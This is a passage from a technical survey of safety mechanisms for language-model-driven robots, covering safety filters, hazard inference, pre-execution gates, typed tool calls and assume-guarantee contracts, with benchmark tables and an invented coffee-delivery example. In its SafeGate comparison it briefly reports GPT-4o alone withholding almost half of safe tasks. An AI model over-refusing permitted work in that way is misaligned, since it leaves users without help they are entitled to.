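| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column mean that the filter enforced the constraints it had. Brunke and colleagues separately tested whether GPT-4o proposes the right constraints, using more than 50 reference constraints. Asked about one pair of objects at a time, the model found 99% of them, but only 60% of its proposals were correct. When it had to list everything at once, the figures fell to 78% and 29%. The researchers adjusted the prompt until the model did well on their test set, so results in unfamiliar homes could be worse.

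Most of these errors restrict the arm needlessly rather than endanger anyone. The filter didn't slow people down in a small study of a bottle-moving task, where they completed 132 moves an hour with it and 120 without. It also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. But the scenes were static apart from what the arm moved, so the map would not include a toddler who walked in.

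### Instructions during the task

People often notice a hazard after the robot has set off. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2025) let a user add a forbidden area at any time with an instruction such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and the software calculates which part of the floor it covers.

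Their filter uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead of a control barrier function (CBF). This method computes every state from which the robot can no longer avoid the forbidden area, for example because it is too close to turn away in time. The filter takes over before the robot enters one of these states. Computing these states from scratch is slow, so the software updates the previous solution.

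In a simulated home gym, the update still took 3 seconds. An instruction given 6 or 9 seconds into the drive came early enough to keep the robot out of the area the user described. At 12 seconds it was too late to keep the robot out entirely, though the filter steered it out as fast as possible. The area the software marked also depended on the user's wording. It was 0.83 times the true size for "floormat and weights" and 4.04 times the true size for "exercise station". A real robot took 26 seconds when avoiding a taped-off area, compared with 18 seconds under a planner that drove through the tape.

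A forbidden area can't express "go slowly". Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, have GPT-4o turn each instruction into a short form. With invented values, a rule for the toddler might be:

`{"type": "slow near", "obj": "child", "buffer": 1.0, "vel_max": 0.3, "angular_vel_max": 0.5}`

This would limit the robot to 0.3 metres per second within a metre of the child. The filter simulates many possible sequences of commands and scores each one by its most dangerous moment. If the requested command leaves too small a margin, the filter substitutes a safer one. It simulates only a short time ahead and samples the sequences at random, so Feng and colleagues can't formally guarantee that the robot will stay safe.

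GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. The table shows results from simulations with perfect sensors:

| Instruction | Obeyed with a collision filter | Obeyed with the language filter | Obeyed and reached the goal with the language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance from something | 0% | 100% | 80% |
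| Move slowly near something | 17% | 93% | 90% |
| Vague, such as "Be extra careful near stairs" | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The robot always obeyed the vague instructions but ran out of time in 40% of those runs. In half of these failures, the perception software had marked too much of the room as off limits. In the other half, the filter kept overriding the controller even though a permitted path existed.

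Another approach is to train one filter that takes the constraint as text. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tests this on picking up and placing objects, wiping tables and stacking blocks. The filter reduced violations, but it generalized only partly to constraints absent from its training.

### CORE and hazards nobody mentioned

On the coffee errand, nobody has told the robot about the toddler. CORE, which Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe, infers constraints from camera images as the robot moves. Unlike RoboGuard, which checks the steps of a plan, it acts on the motion itself:

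1. A vision-language model lists safe and unsafe places in a fixed format, such as `ON(floor)` for a safe one and `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)` for an unsafe one. It can also use `NEAR` and `BETWEEN`, for instance to close off the gap between two traffic cones.
2. Another model finds these objects in the image, and depth measurements place them on a map with cells 20 centimetres wide.
3. The software counts how many measurements mark each cell as safe or unsafe. A cell counts as safe if at least half of them do.
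4. The filter uses the distance to the edge of the safe area as `h`.

In simulation, the researchers gave the robot some tasks that it should complete and others in which its controller headed somewhere it should not go. Each filter had 60 runs:

| Filter | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with the true constraints supplied | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
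| Rules that a language model wrote before the start | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

CORE did much better than the rules written in advance, which shows how much of the relevant information was in the scene. General rules caught only obvious hazards, such as prominent warning signs. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs. All of its failures, in simulation and on Spot, came from inferring the wrong constraint or putting it in the wrong place, not from enforcing it.

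In the wet-floor example, CORE could have kept the robot off the water if someone had put out a sign. But its model takes 4.1 seconds to answer, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second covers about 2 metres. In some failed runs, the model detected the hazard too late. Leaving out the model's written reasoning cut the time to 2.8 seconds, but it also cut accuracy from 91% to 61% for safe places and from 85% to 77% for unsafe ones.

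Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys will avoid every unsafe area, based partly on how often the model detects hazards. If the model detected a hazard in 85% of images and its errors were independent, it would miss the hazard in two images in a row only about 2% of the time. But a sign that is hard to recognise in one image is usually hard to recognise in the next. The researchers therefore assume a lower detection rate and set aside a third of the permitted risk for scenes that the model can't interpret at all. The 90% figure holds only if these allowances are large enough.

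### Continuous risk scores

CORE labels each place as safe or unsafe, with nothing in between. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, instead give every object a risk score between 0 and 1, calculated from four factors:

- kinetic risk, from its estimated mass and its speed relative to the robot;
- potential risk, from its mass and a difference in height, as with a raised pot or a hole in the floor;
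- contact risk, from how sharp it looks;
- thermal risk, from visible steam, smoke or flames.

For each factor, the software multiplies how serious the harm would be by how close the object comes to the robot's route. It then combines the four results:

`risk = 1 − (1 − kinetic) × (1 − potential) × (1 − contact) × (1 − thermal)`

A pot with a thermal risk of 0.5, a potential risk of 0.2 and no other risks would score `1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6`. A factor for which the software has no usable evidence counts as 0.25 instead of zero, so an object with no evidence on any factor would score 0.68. The filter, which builds on *Safe-SAGE*, pushes the robot away more strongly from objects with higher scores, so missing evidence makes the robot more careful.

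Sharp objects scored 0.709 on average and blunt ones 0.576. In simulation, the robot made a wider detour round a person carrying a steaming pot than *Safe-SAGE* did, and it avoided a hole that *Safe-SAGE* drove into. Speed had surprisingly little effect on the score. Raising the requested speed past an obstacle from 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second increased the kinetic energy about sixteenfold, but the score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463.

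All the navigation tests were simulated. The score also describes only the objects around the robot, not what it is carrying, so the toddler's score would be the same whether the robot carried hot coffee or an empty mug.

### Fallbacks prepared in advance

Stopping isn't always safe, so FORTRESS prepares better alternatives before anything goes wrong. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues designed it for situations unlike those a robot has met before, and tested it on a drone that had to land on a roof (*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, 2025).

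While the drone flies normally, a vision-language model looks for empty flat roofs and stores their positions. Another model lists possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". A text-embedding model turns these dangers, and descriptions of places where the robot has operated safely, into lists of numbers that lie close together when their meanings are similar. A new description counts as hazardous if it lies closer to a danger than almost all of the safe descriptions do. Conformal prediction sets the threshold, as in KnowNo.

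When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the software only has to check the surroundings against these thresholds and plan a path to a stored roof. If no safe path exists, it tries another goal. Ganai and colleagues timed each step on the drone's hardware:

| When | Step | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Before an alarm | Find places to land | 5.8 s |
| Before an alarm | List possible dangers | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
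| Before an alarm | Set the thresholds | 3.9 or 5.4 s |
| After an alarm | Check for danger | 0.011 s |
| After an alarm | Plan a path | 1.28 s |

The quick check can distinguish combinations as well as single objects. A walking robot's descriptions of a ladder and of a person were each harmless, but the embedding of "person on a ladder" was close to that of "worker injury". With the best embedding model, the check caught 82% of the hazardous descriptions from that robot and passed 98% of the safe ones. The average of these two rates fell from 90% to 73% and 66% with the other two models reported. The best model for the walking robot was the worst of the three on a test about boats, so engineers would have to test the embedding models for each kind of robot.

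On the coffee errand, a household robot could note in advance which counters are out of the toddler's reach and put the mug on one of them if the child came too close. An engineer would still have to suggest that kind of fallback, because FORTRESS starts from strategies that somebody has written down. FORTRESS also keeps a fixed distance from each danger, which works less well for a moving hazard, such as a running child, than for a stationary one, such as a burning roof.

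### Late hazards and unreliable perception

A CBF's guarantee depends on `h` not changing suddenly. Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from an object that its vision model has identified as a cushion. With a margin of 0.3 metres, `h` is 0.3. The vision model then identifies the object as a child, the margin becomes 1 metre, and `h` drops to −0.4. The robot is now inside the forbidden region, although it broke no rule. With an `α` of 1, the filter makes it back away at 0.4 metres per second, and the jolt could spill the coffee. The proof for CORE excludes such cases by assuming that an update never makes the robot's current position unsafe.

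*System-1/2 Safe Autonomy* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes many other problems that can occur on a real robot. It proposes that a vision-language model should add hazards to the robot's map while conventional planning software chooses the movements. The exploration software worked in simulation, where the constraints were geometric, but the complete system on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, remained "far from robust deployment". The model responded slowly, and the system misplaced hazards, reported some more than once and failed to outline objects correctly. The robot also had an unstable estimate of its own position, limited computing power and fragile basic walking software.

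These problems affect all filters that rely on a model to recognise hazards. If the software places the toddler half a metre too far to the left, the filter will keep the robot away from that spot instead of from the toddler. The thesis abstract doesn't report how often each failure occurred, but most of CORE's failures on Spot also came from errors in locating hazards.

### A filter without the task

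The filter changes the command as little as possible, but the smallest change to a command can still disrupt the errand. If the toddler sits in the robot's path and the controller keeps commanding it to go straight ahead, the smallest permitted change may be to stop. The robot would then wait in front of the child with the hot coffee, even though a slightly longer route past the window is open. A filter that checks only the next command cannot find that route, so the planner needs a signal that its path is blocked.

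A safety filter can enforce limits on distance, speed and, less strictly, tilt, but it can't restore information that doesn't concern motion, such as the planner's uncertainty about which mug the speaker meant. The robot could therefore satisfy every constraint and still bring Ana the wrong drink.

The handover is harder still. A rule to stay 1 metre from people while carrying a hot drink would protect the toddler, but it would also stop the robot from giving Ana her coffee. The rule could name Ana as an exception, but the exception should apply only when she is ready to take the mug, not when the robot passes behind her chair. To apply the exception correctly, the filter would need to receive the current step of the task, who is involved in that step and when it ends.

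## Typed commands and task safety contracts

A planner can tell a filter which step is under way, who is involved and when the step ends only if its message has fields for them. The simplest way to add fields is a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with certain arguments. A schema fixes what each argument may contain. An engineer could define a function called `carry` for the coffee errand:

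| Argument | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| `object` | `mug1` or `mug2` |
| `recipient` | Any person on the robot's current map |
| `contents` | `full`, `empty` or `unknown` |
| `max_speed` | 0.05 to 0.5 metres per second |
| `max_tilt` | 0 to 10 degrees |

Software can check the finished call against the schema and reject it if it doesn't fit. It can also prevent the language model from writing an invalid call. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes converting the schema into a grammar and using constrained decoding, as SELP does, to block any text that would violate the grammar. In OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, training alone got a model to 93% valid output, and adding the grammar raised this to 100%.

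A schema can also stop the planner from leaving out information. The current version, documented in OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, requires the model to fill in every field, so a planner that calls `carry` can't skip `contents`. But the same page warns that a model may invent values when its input doesn't fit the schema, which is a good reason to allow `unknown`.

### A robot that pours

Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, built an interface of this kind for a real robot arm. An instruction such as "pour the water into the cup on the right" goes through these steps:

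1. Camera software locates the objects and gives each one a name, such as `cup_A`. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the names and types of the objects as text, without the image.
2. The model reduces the instruction to a source container, a target container and whether the robot has to pour anything. If two cups fit the description, it can look up more information or ask the user, but it can't move the arm. If the question stays open, the task stops.
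3. For a clear instruction, the software uses a fixed sequence of pick, move, pour and place.
4. Each tool call has to pass three checks. The fields must have the right types, the numbers must be within range, and the objects must exist in the scene.
5. A template turns the call into motions. For `pick`, it generates possible grasps, discards those the arm can't reach, and then plans the approach, the closing of the gripper and the lift.
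6. The software replays the whole motion in a three-dimensional model of the scene. It sends the motion to the arm only if the motion is continuous, within reach and free of collisions.

The model may choose a duration and a tilt angle up to a set maximum, but never a position, joint angle or path. Hong and colleagues ran each task ten times. A trial succeeded if the material reached the target container and the robot put the source container back.

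| Task | Full system | Hand-written script | Language model without the fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

These results support combining a language model with fixed sequences, but they don't show how much the schema contributed, because the language-model baseline used the same schema and motion checks. Removing retries after a failure had the largest measured effect, reducing average success to 25.0%. Removing the safe resting pose between risky stages reduced it to 40.0%.

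The system also moved fruit into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, it misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm hit something as it approached. Only approved motions reach the arm, so the collision check presumably approved this one using an incorrect scene model.

The pouring interface's three-part summary still omits what is in the container, and the arm used the same pouring profile for water, coffee beans and eggs. This transferred the material well enough, but the arm would also pour boiling water the same way as cold water, even with someone's hand nearby.

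### Valid calls with the wrong meaning

Suppose the speaker wants `mug1`, which is full, and the planner sends this:

`carry(object=mug2, recipient=ana, contents=empty, max_speed=0.5, max_tilt=10)`

The schema would reject `mug3` or a speed of 5 metres per second, but it accepts this call because both mugs exist and every number is in range. An engineer could add a rule that lowers the top speed to 0.3 for a full mug, but the rule won't apply if the planner has wrongly entered `empty`.

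dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, are careful about this distinction. Their software for controlling microscopes, which they tested only in simulation, rejects requests such as tilting the specimen stage by 95 degrees. They call this property "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety".

How often valid output has the wrong content depends heavily on the model and the task. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang, 2026) tested a small fine-tuned model on 66 household robot commands. With a grammar and a correction loop, the model produced usable output for 50 commands, but only 32 outputs matched the reference exactly. Of the other 18, 11 were at least 75% similar to the reference, so many of the errors may have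 been small, though even a small error can make a robot pick up the wrong mug.

Larger models have the same problem in tests without robots. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4 scored 99.3% for fitting the schema but 79.8% for getting the values exactly right. The lower score overstates the serious errors, since "United States" counts as wrong when the reference is "American", and the models ran without reasoning where possible. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a pilot with one tiny model on software tasks. Schemas reduced malformed calls but not valid calls that were useless for the task, and the model never completed a task with or without them.

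### SafeGate: authorise, defer or reject

A schema also doesn't check whether the robot should attempt the task. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which is designed to make that check before planning starts.

First, a language model reads the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the user, and what the robot can do. It looks for hazards at three levels: the task, the surroundings and the user. At each level it considers four categories of hazard: physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. The categories are adapted from international safety standards for machinery and personal care robots. For each hazard, the model estimates how severe it is and whether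 it can be prevented. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones.

The software then matches each hazard to a template that people have written in advance, with conditions for preventing that kind of harm. Finally, the gate applies the first of the following rules that fits. "Severe" means the model rated the hazard high or critical.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard can't be prevented | Reject |
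| It is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented | Defer and ask |
| A hazard has no template | Defer until someone writes one |
| A critical fact is missing | Defer and ask |
| The model is unsure whether it has correctly identified a critical hazard | Defer and ask |
| None of these | Authorise |

An order to throw a knife at someone falls under the first rule. For the coffee errand, the model should list a scald as a possible but preventable harm and mark the choice of mug as a critical missing fact. The gate would then defer. Once the speaker had specified the mug, the analysis would run again and the gate could authorise the task.

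Obi and colleagues tested these decisions on a benchmark of 230 written tasks. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard used GPT-4o. The other two baselines were language models that received the same information in a single prompt.

| System | Safe tasks authorised | Unsafe tasks authorised | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
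| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Can't defer |

SafeGate was clearly the best at separating safe tasks from unsafe ones. GPT-4o alone also blocked all 100 unsafe tasks, but it held back almost half of the safe ones. The comparison is less fair to SELP and RoboGuard, which check plans against constraints and weren't designed to screen commands.

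The last column is worrying because SafeGate asked in only 13 of the 46 ambiguous cases, where asking was the right response. Obi and colleagues say that its deferrals need further work, although they also argue that it could resolve some of these cases by reasoning. GPT-4o alone asked in 42 of them, so the simple prompt might have been the better choice for the doubt about Ana's mug.

In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. SELP authorised all ten tasks that were hazardous because information was missing. None of the tasks was safe, so a system that refused everything would also have had a perfect score.

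### Invariants, guards and abort conditions

When the gate authorises a task, SafeGate fills in the matching templates with the names of the actual objects and combines them into a Task Safety Contract. The contract has three parts:

- Invariants must be true in every state.
- Guards must be true before a particular action.
- Abort conditions stop the robot at once if they become true.

The planner receives the contract as instructions in ordinary language. A verifier then checks the finished plan step by step, comparing the predicted state with the contract. If the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the task. While the robot works, a monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation stops the robot, and the planner can't restart it.

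The 230-task test covered only the decision to authorise, defer or reject. Obi and colleagues also tried the contracts on a real robot and found them useful, but they report no numbers for that part.

Here is what a contract for the coffee errand could look like, with invented limits:

```
task        carry mug1 to ana

invariants  carrying_full_mug -> tilt(mug1) <= 6 degrees
            carrying_full_mug -> distance(robot, toddler) >= 1.0 m
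            carrying_full_mug -> speed(robot) <= 0.3 m/s

guards      before pick_up(mug1):         speaker_confirmed(mug1)
            before move:                  toddler_seen_within(0.5 s)
            before hand_over(mug1, ana):  ana_ready_to_take(mug1)

abort if    slipping(mug1)
            person_touching(arm) before hand_over
```

This is much better than a map point. It also solves the handover problem, because the distance rule applies only to the toddler, and a guard makes the robot wait until Ana is ready. Some things are still missing:

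| What the controller might need | In the contract? |
|---|---|
| The coffee goes to Ana | Yes |
| The mug is full and has no lid | Only that it is full |
| The mug must stay upright and move slowly | Yes |
| The toddler may move | Partly: the rule uses the child's current position, but not where the child is heading |
| The precautions apply only while the mug is full | Yes |
| The planner was unsure which mug to take | Partly: a guard requires an answer, but the probabilities are gone |
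| The distance is there to prevent a scald | No |
| Which rule should give way in a conflict | No |
| What to do after stopping | No |

The last omission could be dangerous because stopping isn't always safe. If the toddler runs up to the robot, the distance rule is no longer met, so the robot freezes. The contract doesn't require it to lift the mug or put it somewhere safe.

A monitor that checks the invariants only after each action can also miss a mug that tips over halfway through a `move`, just as the temporal logic rule did. The predicted states that SafeGate's verifier uses include what the robot is holding, which objects are hot and how near people are, but Obi and colleagues don't list tilt or speed among them. An engineer would probably have to pass the tilt and speed limits to a safety filter.

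### The Action Proposal Contract

Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, proposes a message with ten fields, including one for what to do when something goes wrong. He calls it the Action Proposal Contract. The model's output counts as a proposal. A computer on site may approve, change or reject it, and the robot always keeps the power to stop. This is how the fields might look on the coffee errand:

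| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Task intent | Bring Ana her coffee |
| Skill identifier | `carry_open_cup` |
| Target state | Ana is holding `mug1` |
| Preconditions | The speaker has confirmed `mug1` |
| Constraints | At most 0.3 metres per second, at least 1 metre from the toddler |
| Time-to-live | 500 milliseconds |
| State confidence | 0.9 for the toddler's position |
| Authority level | Execute if the checks pass |
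| Fallback policy | Put the mug on the high counter |
| Audit identifier | A number that links to the log |

The fallback would help when the toddler runs up to the robot, if the arm can reach the counter in time. The time-to-live keeps the robot from acting on an outdated proposal, though Ando's example of 500 milliseconds would be hard to meet. If the clock started when the camera took its picture, a model that needs one to three seconds to answer would always be too late.

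The confidence field covers perception and the robot's position, so it has no obvious place for doubt about what the speaker meant. There is also no field for why a constraint applies. Ando's paper presents a design without experiments, so it has no results to compare with SafeGate's.

### Who fills in the fields

All of these messages take work to set up. To move from pouring to fruit, Hong and colleagues had to add a new schema and a new motion template. Obi and colleagues wrote SafeGate's first hazard templates themselves. When a hazard fits none of them, the system prompts the user to create a new template. A home user may never have written a formal safety condition.

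The language model often supplies the values, which is a more serious problem. SafeGate's rules always give the same decision for the same hazard report, but a model writes that report. If the model overlooks the toddler, no hazard matches a template, the gate can authorise the task, and the contract won't contain the distance rule. If a model fills in `contents` correctly nine times in ten, whether the mug is full or empty, the field is exactly as useful as the unreliable weight reading described earlier, and one full mug in ten would still pass the toddler at full speed.

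It therefore makes sense to take safety values from somewhere else where possible. A force sensor can supply the contents, and a parent can set the distance once for every errand. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a robot system that follows a similar principle. Advice about when to use a tool goes into the tool's description, which the model reads. Rules that the model must not be trusted to follow go into hooks, pieces of code that run before or after a call and that the model can't skip. One hook takes fresh distance readings before the robot's base moves, and shortens or blocks the move if something is too close. Force limits and safety around people remain open problems in Thea.

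A correct field is useless if the controller can't act on it. In *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026), a language model turns a wheelchair user's speech into a six-field message. Software then runs five checks and accepts the message, rejects it or asks for clarification. In preliminary tests, the system handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly and completed 16 of 20 deliveries. The word "stop" bypasses the language model, and it halted the robot arm in all 20 trials, typically within 210 milliseconds.

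But once the software accepts a message, it sends the arm's learned policy a fixed sentence from the policy's training. If the user said "slowly, it's hot", the policy would receive the same sentence as for a cold drink. An extra field for temperature would pass every check but have no effect on the arm's motion, like a `move-slowly` action with no slow skill behind it. A schema can't reveal this mismatch, because it describes only what the planner may send. The controller's side also has to state what it can guarantee, and contracts with formal rules for combining components provide a way to do that.

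## Assume-guarantee contracts between layers

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what the component will do while the assumption holds (the guarantee). On the coffee errand, the camera software might assume that the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second (about 46 degrees per second) and guarantee that its estimate of the distance to the toddler is at most 0.3 metres too high. If the robot turns faster, the guarantee no longer applies.

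A Task Safety Contract covers a single task. Assume-guarantee contracts instead cover each component separately and come with rules for combining them. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, use three of these rules:

- Refinement compares two contracts. One contract refines another if it accepts at least the same surroundings and guarantees at least as much. Camera software that tolerates turns of 1.0 radians per second and errs by at most 0.2 metres refines the contract above, so an engineer can install it without rechecking the rest of the robot.
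- Composition joins components. Together they guarantee everything that each one guarantees, and they need both assumptions, except where one component satisfies the other's. If the controller guarantees that it never turns faster than 0.8, nobody else has to ensure this for the camera.
- The quotient works backwards. From the contract for the whole system and the contracts for the existing parts, it computes the contract for a missing part.

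### Computing what a missing controller must do

The quotient has this form:

`assumption: the system's assumption holds, and the existing parts keep their contracts`

`guarantee: the system's guarantee, and everything the existing parts assume`

Suppose the whole robot must stay at least 1.0 metre from the toddler, assuming the child moves no faster than 1 metre per second. The camera software already exists, but the controller doesn't. The quotient requires the controller to keep the true distance at 1.0 metre or more and to turn no faster than 0.8 radians per second. The turning limit comes from the camera's assumption and isn't in the system's contract.

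Here is how the quotient would judge five runs in which the toddler stays within the speed limit:

| Turning speed | Camera error | True distance | Does the controller meet the quotient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 m | 1.1 m | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2 m | 0.9 m | No, it came too close |
| 1.2 | 0.2 m | 1.1 m | No, it turned too fast, although nothing went wrong |
| 0.5 | 0.6 m | 0.7 m | Yes, because the camera broke its contract |
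| 1.2 | 0.6 m | 0.7 m | No, because the fast turn released the camera from its guarantee |

The last row shows why the controller may assume only that the camera keeps its contract. If the controller could instead assume an error of at most 0.3 metres, the 0.6-metre error would release it from its guarantee, and the fast turn would release the camera from its own. Neither would then be responsible for the robot coming within 0.7 metres of the child.

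The quotient also leaves the designer as much freedom as possible, because any other requirement that ensures the system meets its contract refines the quotient.

However, the controller can't observe the true distance, so an engineer has to replace the condition with a stricter one on the reported distance, which here must be at least 1.3 metres. If the report is 0.4 seconds old, the child may have come 0.4 metres closer, and the minimum rises to 1.7 metres before counting the robot's own movement.

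### Contracts in signal temporal logic

Software can compute and check a quotient if engineers write the contracts in a formal language. Damera and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities and clock time. Computing the quotient takes only *and*, *or* and *not*, so the quotient of two contracts in this logic can also be written in it.

The robustness score of a run follows from a few rules:

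- For a single condition, such as `distance ≥ 1.0`, it is the measured margin.
- For *and* and *always*, it is the smallest of the scores being combined.
- For *or* and *eventually*, it is the largest.
- *Not* reverses the sign.

If the robot measures distances of 1.4, 1.15 and 1.3 metres, the requirement "always at least 1.0" scores 0.15. If its fastest turn is 0.75 radians per second, "always at most 0.8" scores 0.05. Joining the two requirements with *and* gives the lower score, 0.05. Since this means comparing metres with radians per second, the sign of the combined score is more informative than its size.

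### A language model supplies a warehouse controller

Damera and colleagues applied the quotient to a simulated warehouse robot. The robot has to drive 12 metres and stop at a dock within 90 seconds, never exceed 0.5 metres per second, and stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its route. Most of its software already exists:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns of at most 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view | Reports at most 0.40 s old that overstate the distance to the person by at most 0.30 m |
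| Localization | Turns of at most 1.0 rad/s in the 2 s before every stop | A position within 0.05 m at rest and 0.50 m while moving |
| Drive | Turns of at most 1.0 rad/s | Movement at most 0.02 m beyond what the speed commands allow |

Qwen3.8, a language model with 27 billion parameters, had to write the missing local controller, which sets the robot's speed and turning rate 20 times a second. The model delivers the program before the robot moves and takes no part in the run. The study therefore tests what happens when the model's instructions leave out facts about the neighbouring components, not whether a planner can pass on something it notices during an errand, such as a full mug.

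The model received the assignment in one of three forms:

- The natural-language task described the mission and every limit in the table in words. It left the model to work out the safety margins.
- The mission-only requirement stated the mission in formulas and treated every reported position as exact and current. It omitted the errors, the delays and the turning limits.
- The computed requirement was the quotient, rewritten in terms of what the controller can observe. It included the turning limits and a rule about the worker.

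The rule about the worker was:

`reported distance ≥ 0.74 + robot's possible movement + 1.5 × (age of report + time to next command)`

The 0.74 metres is the sum of the required 0.40, the 0.30 of perception error and two tolerances of 0.02. The 1.5 is the speed, in metres per second, at which the worker's nearest limb might approach. The minimum is `0.74 + 0.225 + 0.675 = 1.64` metres if the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the report is 0.40 seconds old and the next command is 0.05 seconds away. Under the mission-only requirement, the minimum is 0.40 metres.

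### Why tests with ideal neighbours miss the problem

Each controller first had to pass tests in which simple stand-ins replaced the other components. The mission-only requirement assumes that those components are ideal, so its tests used ideal stand-ins. An ideal camera reports the worker's exact position however fast the robot turns, so a controller can't make the camera fail.

Damera and colleagues prove that such tests give the same result for any two controllers that behave alike with ideal neighbours, even if one of them would be unsafe with real ones. Running more of these tests doesn't help. Engineers who know the turning limits can catch fast turns by checking the controller's commands against those limits. They can catch missing safety margins by giving the stand-ins the largest errors and delays that the contracts allow. Damera and colleagues did this for the other two forms of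 the assignment.

With all three forms, Qwen3.8 failed in six attempts to write a controller that passed the tests, and in six more to write a program that adjusts the commands of an existing route follower. It then had to choose from 384 ready-made designs. The results therefore mostly show how well each requirement separates safe designs from unsafe ones.

Twelve of the 384 designs met the computed requirement, and all 12 were safe even when the neighbours performed as badly as their contracts allow. The mission-only requirement admitted 112 designs, but 88 of them were unsafe under the same conditions. The model's first choice under the mission-only requirement was safe, but three of 20 further choices were not.

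### Results with the complete robot

Damera and colleagues used the complete simulated robot to test one of those three unsafe choices, the other selected controllers, and a controller they had written themselves. The "hard setting" is a situation they searched for in which the neighbours work close to the limits of their contracts. The table shows how many runs met the system's contract.

| Controller | 30 standard runs | Hard setting | Closest to the worker |
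|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen under the computed requirement | 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Chosen under the natural-language task | 30 | Not counted | 1.22 m |
| First choice, mission-only | 30 | Not run | 1.57 m |
| Later choice, mission-only | 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Hand-written to the letter of the mission-only requirement | 0 | Not run | Contact in 29 runs |

The unsafe choice passed all 30 standard runs, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Even with no failures in 30 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of failure is `1 − 0.05^(1/30)`, or 9.5%. At the hard setting, the same controller came too close to the worker in six of 22 runs, while every neighbour kept its contract. Damera and colleagues chose that setting to expose the fault, so the result doesn't estimate how often the controller would fail in ordinary use.

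Separate tests of the turning limits used a controller that spins at 1.2 radians per second before it docks. It passed every mission-only test but failed the computed requirement every time. In all nine live runs, the spin disturbed the position estimate, and the robot reported that it had docked when it was 0.26 metres away. The paper's own reference controller originally turned at 1.9 radians per second and had to be slowed down.

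With the natural-language task, the model's choice was safe at the contractual limits, and in one run recorded at the hard setting the robot stopped 1.25 metres from the worker. This task contained the same facts as the computed requirement, so the study is good evidence for including the neighbours' limits but weak evidence that formulas work better than words.

Formulas have a clearer advantage when a component changes. When Damera and colleagues allowed perception reports to be 0.80 seconds old instead of 0.40, the number of safe designs in an earlier set of tests fell from 24 to 12. The mission-only requirement still admitted 120 designs. The recomputed requirement admitted none, excluding the 12 safe designs along with all the unsafe ones. With a natural-language task, someone would have had to notice the change and rewrite the task by hand.

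### ECM Contracts and documented software bugs

Components can also conflict over coordinate frames, control of the arm, and similar details. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for embodied capability modules, separately published pieces of robot software for jobs such as navigation or grasping. A checker compares the contracts before the robot runs.

They tested the checker on bugs that others had documented in ROS 2 and its predecessor, ROS 1. The table shows the six dimensions of a contract, with a possible entry for a module that carries mugs. A bug can belong to more than one dimension.

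| Dimension | Possible entry | ROS 1 bugs predicted | ROS 2 bugs predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Positions are in metres, in the map's frame | 4 of 14 | 0 of 5 |
| Behaviour | The gripper is closed before the robot moves | 0 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
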